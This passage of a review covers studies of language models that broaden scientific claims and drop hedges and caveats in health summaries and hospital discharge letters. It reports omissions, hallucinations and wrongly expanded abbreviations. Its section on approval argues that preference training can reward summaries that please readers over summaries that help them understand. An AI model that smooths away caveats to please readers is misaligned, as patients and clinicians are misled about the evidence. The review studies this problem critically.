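| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

None of the differences between the specialists and Sonnet was statistically significant, but there were only 50 ratings per writer, and the gap in usefulness (p = 0.057) could well be real. The reviewers preferred the human answer in 26 of 50 cases and identified it in 32, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from guessing. They valued clinical judgment, well-chosen references and practical details such as doses. One reviewer identified the human answer but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dose ranges.

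These were syntheses of many studies, written in early 2025, so they don't test whether newer models can summarize a single paper. The scoring would also have missed many overgeneralizations. Reviewers deducted points for invented content, fabricated citations and misinterpretation of the literature, but a reader would notice a slightly too broad claim only by checking the cited study. Sonnet could therefore still have made broader claims than its sources supported, despite its high score for correctness.

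### Newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025. Grawitch later tried their three prompts with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an informal check on just one article, their own paper, and the same generalizations didn't reliably appear. Nobody seems to have repeated the full coding with 2026 models, but two larger experiments have tested newer models for closely related errors.

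Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often a rewrite changes the certainty of a claim, for example by turning "X may cause Y" into "X causes Y". They gave models 397 single-sentence scientific findings to paraphrase or rewrite as news. GPT-5.4-mini then judged which version sounded more certain, comparing each pair in both orders. In a check with 129 people, the model's judgments matched the group's average view better than a typical individual's did, though people often disagreed with each other.

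The five smaller models in the main test changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings even when only paraphrasing them. The table shows the results for larger models rewriting findings as news.

| Model | More certain than source | Less certain than source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, so not all current models tend to exaggerate. Human-written news versions of these findings differed in certainty from the source in 23.9% of cases, though the journalists were doing a different task. In a less thoroughly validated test on 500 whole abstracts, the smaller models made 11% to 23% of the claims more certain and 2% to 4% less certain.

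Two pieces of advice from 2025 don't hold up well here. Setting the temperature to 0 increased the distortion, mostly towards greater certainty, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee had found that it reduced overgeneralization. General instructions to preserve the meaning and avoid unsupported content didn't backfire, but they barely helped with paraphrases. They lowered the share that became more certain from 26.7% to 24.6%, and adding an instruction to preserve certainty lowered it to 19.4%. This fits the earlier evidence that a prompt works better when it specifies the content at risk. Even with all these instructions, about 40% of the paraphrases still became more or less certain.

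*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) covers the most recent models. Research agents search for sources and write long reports with citations. One report claimed that three cost-saving techniques together would keep a very large model fast, although none of the cited evidence tested them together. For each main conclusion in a report, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for qualifications and contrary evidence. A model judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

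On one set of research questions, 27% to 29% of the conclusions by two GPT-5.6 models scored 3 or worse, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or worse. Still, the Claude models no longer look safest, at least for reports that combine many sources, although Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarizing science in 2025.

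The problem arose partly because the agents read little of what they cited. Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on search results. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave it the full documents, instructions to match its claims to the evidence, or both.

| Sonnet 5's set-up | Conclusions scoring 3 or worse |
|---|---|
| Web search | 61% |
| Web search, with instructions | 44% |
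| Full documents | 51% |
| Full documents, with instructions | 25% |

The reports written from full documents were longer, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. The model needed access to the qualifications and something that led it to include them.

### Why models broaden claims

Chatbots may have learned from scientists to overgeneralize. Benjamin Chin-Yee points out in Utrecht University's announcement that human experts also generalize too far, for example from Western samples to all people. Cautious writing may also be getting rarer. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words stayed about as common. If researchers are using models that remove hedges, later models will learn from the less cautious text. But imitation doesn't explain why a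 model would broaden the claims in 73 of 80 restricted medical abstracts when its input contains the careful wording.

Models may also have trouble putting uncertainty into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of simulated predictions, such as the probability of a flood. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on whether stronger words went with higher numbers, and deducted points for phrases that a model never used.

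GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but 0.37 on uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Supplying the summary statistics directly didn't help, so they apparently struggled to choose the words. The test was rather strict, though. For a risk near 50%, the standard deviation of the simulated predictions ranged only from 1.6 to about 7 percentage points, so it isn't obvious that any of these predictions should have been called "highly uncertain". When the researchers scored uncertainty by variance instead, GPT-5.4 reached 0.57. Choosing middling phrases also can't by itself explain why summaries turn "may" into "is".

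The explanation most relevant to this report is training for helpfulness. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident claims that seem to apply to everyone, so models learn to make them. In support, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, overgeneralized less than most other new models. This is weak evidence, since a preview label doesn't show how much preference training a model has had.

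The later study of generics gives some evidence against the idea. When asked how best to report a finding, 64% of the people who chose a wording preferred "This study suggests", and only 6% preferred the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, calling it "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". If raters shared the participants' preferences and rated accordingly, training should have taught the model to attribute findings to a study.

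But raters usually compare whole answers and may never think about the choice between "is" and "suggests". When people in the same study rated findings without comparing the wordings, they found hedged findings slightly less credible than generics, by 0.14 points out of 5, and past-tense findings slightly more credible, by 0.05. Training can magnify even a slight preference, so it could remove hedges, but these ratings give no reason to expect a shift to the present tense. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which a preference for confident wording appeared after training on human feedback, and reward models penalized expressions of uncertainty. The models in that work answered questions and had no source text to represent faithfully.

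The direct test would be to have one model summarize the same abstracts before and after preference training, then count the conditions it drops and the tenses it changes. In a similar test by Stiennon and colleagues, accuracy improved after training, but the Reddit posts they used had few conditions to drop.

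## Plain-language health summaries and what readers notice

Patients usually have only the summary of a trial, whereas a doctor who doubts a chatbot's summary can look up the trial itself. It therefore matters whether people without medical training can tell a faithful health summary from one that is just pleasant to read. To find out, researchers need to measure how well a text agrees with its source, how readers rate it, and how much they understand after reading it, but few studies measure all three.

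### What experts find when they check

In *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), two fifth-year medical students checked 345 plain-language summaries of 115 abstracts of randomized trials. GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca, all now old models, wrote the summaries. The students looked for the parts of a trial that doctors call PICO: the population (who took part), the intervention (the treatment), the comparator (what the other participants received instead) and the outcome (what the researchers measured). They gave each part a 4 if the summary described it accurately, a 3 if the description was vague or slightly wrong, a 2 if it was seriously wrong or incomplete, and a 1 if the part was missing. They scored the reported results the same way and judged whether anything the model had added was true.

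| Model | Average score (1–4) | School grades easier than the abstract | Word overlap with the abstract | Summaries with a false addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.53 | −0.6 | 0.48 | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 3.33 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 31% |
| Llama-2 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 0.14 | 38% |

The table only partly supports the clear trade-off that Joseph and colleagues see between simplicity and factuality. Alpaca scored highest on factuality largely because it copied from the abstracts, deleting parts but keeping much of the technical wording, so its summaries were no easier to read than the originals. GPT-4 and Llama-2 simplified by the same amount, yet Llama-2 scored a third of a point lower on factuality. How much accuracy a summary loses at a given reading level therefore also depends on the model.

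The models described treatments and outcomes better than they described populations and comparison groups, the details that limit a finding. In one trial, participants received either general advice on healthy eating or one of several levels of personalized advice. One of those levels included a test for a gene that makes the vitamin folate more important. GPT-4's summary left out the group that received general advice and instead reported that people with the gene ate no more folate than people without it. The summary reads smoothly, but readers can't tell from it what the trial found.

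Some additions were friendly in tone. GPT-4 ended its summary of a trial of morphine injections for arthritic knees by suggesting the injections for "granny or grandpa", which the evaluators called bad advice. In its summary of a study that set out to determine whether raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats, Llama-2 wrote that the drug "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones".

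PICO is a good checklist for a trial's findings, but it doesn't cover warnings like the one in the kidney note. Rewrite B leaves out the ibuprofen warning and would still score well on population, intervention and outcome.

Githinji and colleagues compared two models, Mistral Small 3 and Qwen 2.5, which labelled the changes they made to each sentence. Both mostly replaced jargon with everyday words. Mistral also tended to drop details or leave the wording alone, while Qwen added explanations and replaced specific concepts with general ones. On BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in two texts, Mistral's and human experts' versions both scored 0.91 against the source, and Qwen's scored 0.89.

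Githinji and colleagues conclude that Mistral balances readability and accuracy better than Qwen, which may be right, but their evidence is thin. In their data, BERTScore rose and fell almost exactly with simple word overlap, so Qwen probably lost points for accurate explanations as well as for errors. The readability ranking also depended on the formula. The experts' versions scored about a grade harder than the models' on Flesch-Kincaid, but almost three grades easier on Dale-Chall, which counts words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones. No lay readers took part, so the study could not settle which texts were easier for them.

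### Ratings and understanding

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested summaries on 150 crowd workers without medical training. They took 50 biomedical abstracts with published human-written plain-language summaries and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each. Four of the prompts each stressed one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), one stressed all four, and one stressed none. For each summary, a reader answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and results, and rated how simple and coherent the text was. The reader then saw the summary next to the abstract and rated its faithfulness, its informativeness and the background it supplied.

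Readers who had the abstract in front of them rated GPT-4's summaries about as highly as the human-written ones, even for faithfulness. But they answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written text, even though GPT-4's summaries had better readability scores. The summaries GPT-4 wrote when instructed to be simple received the lowest ratings for simplicity.

The study doesn't establish what made the human texts easier to understand. They were shorter, which may have helped. Another language model, Llama 3, wrote the questions, and readers of every version got the same ones. If Llama 3 based the questions on the human summaries, those summaries had an advantage.

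The ratings were also of some use. Guo and colleagues separately analyzed the 459 responses that passed an attention check and were neither very quick nor very slow. Among these, a faithfulness rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about five percentage points more correct answers, and a simplicity rating one standard deviation higher with about four. Readers answered the questions before rating the texts, so some may have rated a text highly because the questions had seemed easy.

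Simplifying a text with a model can improve readers' understanding. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, randomly assigned 4,563 people to read short texts in the original, in a version simplified by Google's Gemini, or in both. The researchers, all at Google, had tuned the simplifier for fidelity as well as readability. People who read only the simplified text answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for those who read the original, and the gain for biomedical papers was 14.6 points.

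Readers' confidence did not reliably track these gains. The paper reports increases of 3.5 to 14.6 points in four of the six subject areas. The overall gain was only 3.9 points, so accuracy in the other two areas, biology and literature, must have fallen by about two points on average. That drop could be due to chance, but readers' confidence in their answers rose significantly in both areas. Guidroz and colleagues warn that greater confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension.

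A simplified text can improve comprehension without being faithful, as the study's most successful example shows. The largest gain, 38 points, was on a question about what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines scarring with emphysema. The simplified text explained the technical terms, which evidently helped readers. But it also said the disease was "becoming more common", where the original said "increasingly recognized". Doctors can diagnose a disease more often without more people having it. The simplified text also changed a "lack of specific treatment options" to "limited treatment options". The readers who gained most may therefore have also picked up a false belief, which a question about lung function wouldn't reveal.

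Readers may not notice when a simple text leaves information out. August, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Audience*, had a science writer summarize ten popular research papers for high-school students and again for college-educated adults, and used sentences from the papers as the most complex version. People who had never heard of a topic rated the information in the simplest version as more valuable than the papers' own sentences, by half a point out of five, although it contained less. This is reasonable, since information that people can't follow is worth little to them, but it means that such ratings don't penalize omissions.

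Including a caveat doesn't ensure that people read it, either. August and colleagues put each summary's answers to five questions behind headings that readers had to click. Across their three experiments, the section on the study's limitations made up 25% of the skipped sections, compared with the 20% expected if readers had skipped all five equally often. In the experiment with the science writer's texts, people who knew a topic fairly well opened fewer sections of the simplest version than of the most complex one, though only 26 of the 597 readings came from such people. In Guo and colleagues' study, readers who called themselves experts got the fewest questions right.

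### Expert summaries against personalized ones

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model and let readers influence the summary. It used abstracts from Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Each abstract came with a plain-language summary written by the review's authors or editors. Fifty people without medical training each read about six reviews. For the first three, they read the expert-written summary. For the other three, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the abstract, and the chatbot then wrote a new summary from the abstract and the conversation.

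Medical annotators chose four comprehension questions for each review from a set drafted by GPT-4o, so a reader could score up to 12 in each condition. The average score rose from 9.03 with the expert plain-language summaries to 9.83 with the personalized ones (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.21 to 1.39). Scores went up for 27 readers and down for 13. All the questions could be answered from the expert summaries alone, which if anything should have favoured those summaries.

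Readers also rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about. The rating for explaining unfamiliar concepts rose most, from 3.82 to 4.27 out of 5, and perceived faithfulness rose from 4.05 to 4.28.

However, the ratings did not correlate with comprehension, with no correlation stronger than 0.08 in either direction. With only 50 readers, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.35, so the result doesn't contradict the weak link that Guo and colleagues found. People who gave generous ratings understood no more than people who gave strict ones, but that doesn't mean a given reader would prefer the summary they understood less. On average, ratings and comprehension rose together when the same people moved from one kind of summary to the other. The safest conclusion is that a reader's high rating is not evidence that they understood the summary.

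Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't isolate the effect of personalization. The personalized condition also involved a conversation about the review, a different writer, a different style and a shorter text (285 words on average, against 398). Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice with the questions may have helped them in the personalized condition. The researchers chose this order because skills learned from the chatbot might otherwise have raised scores on the expert summaries. They found no steady improvement across the three reviews within either condition, which makes a practice effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

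Readers also saw different reviews in the two conditions, and each review had only one to three readers per condition. Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, 33 didn't finish the study, and those who stayed may have been more motivated. Nobody read a GPT-5.2 summary without first talking to the chatbot, so the study can't show whether newer models have closed the gap that Guo and colleagues found.

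The researchers read the conversations of the five people whose scores fell by more than one point. One had asked about programs to improve children's diet and exercise in childcare. The chatbot described what such programs often include, and the reader then chose answers that contradicted the review's conclusion that the programs had little or no effect. Another had asked about the drugs acetylcysteine and carbocysteine. The chatbot stressed that doctors recommend them for children over two, and the reader later picked the older children in a question about safety problems in children under two. That reply would probably have passed a check for false statements, although it drew attention away from the warning about younger children. These five people had averaged 11 out of 12 with the expert summaries, so some decline was likely in any case.

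In a separate test, Chan and colleagues measured how personalization affects faithfulness. Five models summarized the abstracts with no information about the reader, with structured data from the reader's survey answers, or with the same data rewritten as a short first-person story. GPT-4o mini split each summary into claims. GPT-5.2 then scored each claim that restated the abstract, giving 1 if the abstract fully supported it, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it did not. The table shows the average score, a form of support rate.

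| Model | No reader data | Structured data | First-person story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.923 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.923 |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 0.940 | 0.918 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.919 | 0.865 | 0.864 |

GPT-5.2's shortfall from full support doubled from 2.4% to 4.8% with structured data and reached 7.7% with the story. But its summaries became much more useful to the particular reader, supplying 55% of the definitions, background and examples that readers had asked for with structured data, up from 33%. The explanatory material that models added also became less reliable. When GPT-5.2 checked its own added claims against five passages from the medical database PubMed, their score fell from 0.64 to 0.51 with structured data and 0.49 with the story. Some of these claims may have been true but absent from the five passages.

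The decline is small, and GPT-5.2 judged its own summaries as well as the other models'. The model agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 91% of 77 sampled claims, so its error rate is larger than most of the differences in the table. Still, all five models scored lower with either kind of reader data, which would be surprising if the drop were only noise. The test didn't measure omissions.

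Participants rated different summaries from these, so the experiment doesn't show that they rated less faithful texts as more faithful. But the fall from 0.976 to 0.923 means about one more unsupported claim in every 19. A reader who notices how well a summary answers their questions is unlikely to spot the extra unsupported claims.

### A trial that favours ChatGPT

The strongest evidence for machine-written health summaries comes from a non-inferiority trial by Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*. Such a trial tests whether a new method is worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance, here one point out of ten. ChatGPT-4o wrote summaries of 18 Cochrane reviews from their abstracts. Eleven laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group assessed these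 and the 18 published summaries without knowing who had written which. The two editorial members, both co-authors of the study, also completed a checklist based on Cochrane's guidance.

| | ChatGPT-4o | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Information (median out of 10) | 9 | 8 |
| Readability (median out of 10) | 10 | 8 |
| Level of detail (median out of 10) | 9 | 8 |
| Good enough to submit | 64% | 36% |
| Checklist: summarizes the results sufficiently | 94% | 61% |
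| Checklist: describes the limitations sufficiently | 64% | 36% |

The most interesting result is that the published human summaries did worse than ChatGPT's on limitations, which a summary optimized to be pleasant might be expected to drop. A general preference for human or machine writing is unlikely to explain this, since the assessors correctly identified ChatGPT's summaries only 20% of the time.

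The trial measured approval and adherence to guidance, not comprehension. None of the checklist's ten items compared the summary's claims with the review, so a fluent summary that distorted the review could have received full marks. In that respect, the findings are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues, whose readers also didn't distinguish between the two kinds of summary in their ratings but learned more from one.

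ChatGPT's success depended largely on the prompt. With several early prompts, it invented content, left things out or changed the meaning, so Ágústsdóttir and colleagues revised the instructions until the output seemed accurate and complete. The final prompt followed Cochrane's guidance, which the human authors may not have followed themselves. A patient who pastes in an abstract and asks for a simple explanation has no such prompt, so the trial is better evidence of what a careful editor can get from the model than of what patients get.

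### What approval can teach a model

Preference training, as in the experiment with Reddit summaries, rewards a model for texts that raters choose. Suppose raters' choices depend on how pleasant a summary is, $P$, and how much it helps them understand, $U$, so that the model's reward is

$$r = aP + bU.$$

If making the text one unit more pleasant lowers understanding by $c$ units, the change raises the reward whenever $a > bc$, where $a$ and $b$ are the reward's weights on pleasantness and understanding. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, training would favour a more pleasant text as long as each added unit of pleasantness lowered understanding by less than five units. If $b$ is zero, it would do so however much understanding fell.

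Nobody has measured $a$ and $b$ for health summaries, and the studies suggest different values. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, readers on average preferred the kind of summary they understood better, so training a model on their approval would have favored summaries that readers understand. Guo and colleagues' readers gave similar ratings to texts that differed in how much readers learned from them, which suggests that $b$ is close to zero. Training on those ratings would mostly have reinforced whatever else the readers liked, and the harm would depend on $c$. A clearer sentence is often both more pleasant and easier to understand, and in that case training on approval does no harm. But dropping a caveat may please readers and leave them knowing less.

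Replacing the raters with a model judge doesn't obviously help. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), a study of summaries of patients' own records, longer texts tended to score higher for usefulness but not for factual correctness.

Guo and colleagues propose training models on reader comprehension instead. People would read a summary and answer questions about it, and the reward would be the share of correct answers. As with the automatic question-answering measures, this would penalize omissions only if the questions came from the source. Even then, someone would have to decide which facts a patient needs. Guo and colleagues' own questions are about motivation, methods and results, and questions like these wouldn't cover the ibuprofen warning. The reward would also need a separate check against the source, because readers can answer every question correctly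 and still wrongly believe that a lung disease is becoming more common.

Collecting enough answers from people is another obstacle. Guidroz and colleagues collected almost 50,000 answers to test 31 short texts, and training a model requires scores for thousands of texts. A language model could answer the questions instead, but it may answer correctly despite jargon that would confuse a patient, or because its training data included the warning against taking the drug with ibuprofen.

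## AI-written hospital discharge documents

When a patient leaves hospital, the doctors there write a discharge summary, which tells the family doctor what happened and what should happen next. Language models rewrite finished summaries as letters for patients, and also draft new summaries for clinicians from the notes in a patient's record. A doctor has already chosen what matters in a finished summary, and any fact the model drops from the letter is still in the doctor's version. But the model itself chooses what goes into a draft, and a fact it leaves out may never reach the family doctor.

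### Letters rewritten for patients

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 rewrote 50 summaries from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group. Doctors on the research team spent six weeks refining the prompt through hundreds of versions. Their stated goal was a summary at a sixth-grade reading level, and they aimed for a single page. The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338, and the average Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 11.0 to 6.2.

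Twenty-five resident physicians (doctors still training in a specialty) then compared the rewrites with the originals. Two of them reviewed each rewrite, for a total of 100 reviews. They gave the top mark for accuracy in 54 reviews, found every required element complete in 56, and saw a possible safety risk in 18. Of the 46 reviews that reported an inaccuracy, 24 described an omission and only 4 a hallucination. Some of the others described misleading wording. For example, one rewrite mentioned "water pills for heart problems", which could suggest that the patient's heart had been failing, when the hospital had only restarted the patient's usual medicines.

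Zaretsky and colleagues attributed much of the omission to their own prompt, which they had tuned for readability. Short sentences and short documents count as easier to understand, but they leave little room to explain a complicated illness. This explanation is plausible, but the team tested only one prompt, so they couldn't compare it with a less aggressive one. If fitting everything into a short document caused the omissions, rewrites of the longest originals should have been the least accurate, yet the team found no association between an original's length and the accuracy of its rewrite. With a sample of 50, they could easily have missed a moderate association.

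The accuracy ratings are unreliable. The two doctors who reviewed each rewrite agreed only 48% of the time on whether it deserved the top mark, which is no better than chance. The figure of 54 in 100 is therefore an average of opinions and can't show which rewrites were faulty. Doctors agreed far more often (88%) on whether a required element was complete, but the eight elements were items such as dates, diagnoses and procedures. NYU Langone puts instructions to patients in a separate document, so a rewrite of the kidney note that lost the ibuprofen warning could still have counted as complete.

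Zaretsky and colleagues worried more about hallucinations than omissions, because patients can also see the original summary, which includes whatever the rewrite omits. Access to the original seems a weak safeguard, since patients who need a rewrite are unlikely to check it against the original.

Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, set no such limit and got much longer texts. They had GPT-4o simplify 20 German summaries of heart patients' hospital stays. For one set of rewrites, they pasted in the whole summary and asked for an explanation in simple language. For the other, they pasted in its four sections (diagnoses, the account of the stay, medications and recommendations) one at a time within the same chat. Twelve doctors rated the rewrites against the originals, three per rewrite.

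| | Original | Whole text at once | Section by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 287 | 381.5 | 866 |
| Reading ease (0–100, higher is easier) | 17.7 | 43.0 | 47.8 |
| Doctors agreed it was complete | – | 78% | 92% |
| Doctors agreed it was correct | – | 85% | 80% |
| Doctors agreed it was harmless | – | 83% | 88% |

The researchers had expected the model to process each section more thoroughly and to use its earlier answers as examples for the later ones. A simpler explanation is that a chat model may write answers of a similar length whatever the length of the source, so four requests produce four full answers. Splitting the summary also protects its short sections, because a drug warning then shares space only with other facts about medicines instead of with the story of the entire stay. Rust and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because they didn't ask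 for an 800-word rewrite of the whole text.

Completeness improved by 8 ratings out of 60, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Correctness fell by only 3 ratings, a small drop for a text more than twice as long. Completeness and reading ease rose together, so the text could become more readable without losing content when the model was allowed to write more. No patients took part, so the study doesn't show whether they would read 866 words.

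### What readers learn from the letters

Two studies published in 2026 tested readers instead of asking doctors what readers would understand. For *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 people whom German medical schools had trained to act as patients. Each read a hospital letter about high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or diabetic kidney disease and GPT-4's version of it, in random order. They answered open questions with the text still in view. Doctors had listed 24 facts per letter that a patient needs to know to stay safe. Raters checked which of these facts each answer contained, without knowing which version an answer was about.

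Participants fully stated 45.7% of the facts after reading GPT-4's version, compared with 38.5% after reading the hospital letter. The share of facts they missed was 24.3% with GPT-4's version and 34.8% with the letter. The gain was largest for medication, where the share of fully stated facts rose from 50.8% to 66.9%, and smallest for advice on lifestyle and managing the disease.

GPT-4 left 5 of the 72 facts out of its letters, and the researchers excluded those five when scoring both versions. That makes sense for measuring how well people understand what a letter contains, but a patient at home can't learn a fact the letter omits. Assuming readers of the hospital letters would have stated the missing five facts as often as the others, counting them would lower GPT-4's figure from 45.7% to 42.5% (45.7% × 67/72) and shrink the gain from 7.2 to 4.0 percentage points.

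*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit. The participants were 341 Italian adults recruited through social media and, separately, 791 medical and nursing students. Each person read either an invented hospital letter or GPT-4's unedited rewrite of it, depending on whether their age was odd or even. The adults' median comprehension score was 4 out of 5 with the rewrite and 2 with the original, and the students' medians were 4 and 3 out of 6. The difference was largest among adults with no background in health care, whose median was 3.5 with the rewrite and 1 with the original.

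Readers of the rewrite were no better at finding the date of the follow-up appointment. The rewrites also scored about the same as the originals on the Gulpease index, an Italian readability formula based on counts of letters and sentences, so a developer who judged the letters by that index would have missed the improvement. The improvement probably came from clearer organization and explicit explanations, which the prompt asked for and the index doesn't measure.

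Assigning people to groups by age is less reliable than assigning them at random, but it probably did little harm. A bigger weakness is that each study used a single source letter. Having hundreds of readers makes the estimate for that letter precise, but provides little evidence about other letters. About a quarter of the adults dropped out before finishing the comprehension questions, in equal proportions from both groups. Neither Bert and colleagues' readers nor Holderried and colleagues' actors had just left hospital, when people have the most reason to read closely but may find it hardest.

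### Summaries drafted for doctors

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 physician-written summaries from a teaching hospital in Groningen with GPT-4o's unedited summaries of the same stays. The model ran inside the hospital's record system. Two clinicians rated each pair from 1 to 5 without knowing which summary was which.

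| Median rating, or average length | GPT-4o | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total (out of 15) | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words | 124 | 204 |

Mehri and colleagues emphasize that the total scores did not differ. But in a total, a gain in conciseness can offset a loss in completeness. A summary of the kidney note that dropped the ibuprofen warning could lose one point for completeness, gain one for conciseness, and tie with the summary that kept it. Clinicians also judged whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but 85.3% of the model's, and both rejected nine of the model's and none of the physicians'. Some of that gap could reflect the model's recognizably machine-like style.

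Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or lower for completeness. Ten of these lacked part of the clinical course, nine the management plan and five details of medication. One reason may be that the model barely varied the length of its summaries, which all fell between 68 and 176 words, while physicians' ranged from 40 to 966. Some of the physicians' long summaries were surely padded, but a complicated stay needs more words than a simple one. The prompt, which belongs to the software vendor and couldn't be changed by the hospital, also instructed the model to omit routine or non-critical details.

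The reviewers didn't have the patients' full records, so they could notice a missing fact only if the summary made no sense without it or the other summary in the pair included it. They also couldn't check the records for invented facts. Mehri and colleagues report that the reviewers identified no hallucinations, but this means only that nothing in the summaries looked implausible.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith et al., 2025) examined AI-written summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of GPT-4's summaries, 47% omitted clinically relevant information, 42% contained a hallucination and 10% contained an inaccuracy. Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan, which the next doctor acts on. Omissions were most common in the physical examination findings and the patient's account of the problem.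 A third of GPT-4's summaries had no errors, compared with a tenth of those by the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports much more favourable results. Researchers had GPT-4o mini draft summaries for half of 1,294 past hospital stays and kept the clinicians' own summaries for the other half. Twelve doctors who regularly write such documents rated them without knowing which were AI-written. They judged 92% of the AI summaries fit to sign with no more than minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. They also rated the AI summaries as more complete, the reverse of the Dutch finding.

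GPT-4o mini is smaller and weaker than GPT-4o, so ability can't explain why it compared more favorably with doctors. The prompts may explain it, since clinicians helped design the one used in London, whereas the Dutch hospital had to use the vendor's. The London reviewers also had the full records, so they could see what the doctors had left out. The doctors' summaries were also harder to beat in Groningen, where physicians scored close to the maximum, than in London, where doctors considered nearly a third of their colleagues' summaries unfit to sign without substantial changes. An AI summary can be more complete than one written by a hurried doctor and still omit something the patient needs.

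Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, also reports that reviewers scored 26.2% of the AI summaries at 3 or higher for possible harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. If only 8% of the AI summaries needed more than minor changes, at least 18% must have been rated potentially harmful even though they needed only minor changes or none. Adding a missing warning such as "do not take with ibuprofen" is a minor change, but a doctor has to notice first that it is missing.

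### What doctors catch when they check a draft

Hospitals usually answer concerns about errors by requiring a doctor to approve each draft. Groningen, for example, now requires its clinicians to review and edit the text before using it. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026, reports a randomized trial of AI drafts that doctors checked. Researchers assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive either the usual template-based documents or documents drafted by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of which had AI drafts.

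| Error in the AI drafts | Found | Corrected by doctors | Left in the final record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they weren't simply signing whatever the AI wrote. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference between additions and abbreviations. With only 22 errors of each kind, the exact rates are uncertain, but the 95% ranges, roughly 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations, don't overlap.

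Expanding abbreviations to make medical writing readable can introduce errors. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice a symptom the child never had, but a wrong expansion is easier to miss because it appears where the doctor expects a medical term and fits the letters in the notes. A reader puzzled by the abbreviation might have asked what it meant, but the wrong expansion seems clear and gives them no reason to ask.

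Errors in expanding abbreviations should be fairly easy to reduce. Software could show each expansion beside the abbreviation it replaced, or take expansions from a list that the hospital maintains. Yesil recommends that hospitals compare unedited drafts with final records to find the errors that persist, because counting edits finds only the errors that doctors noticed.

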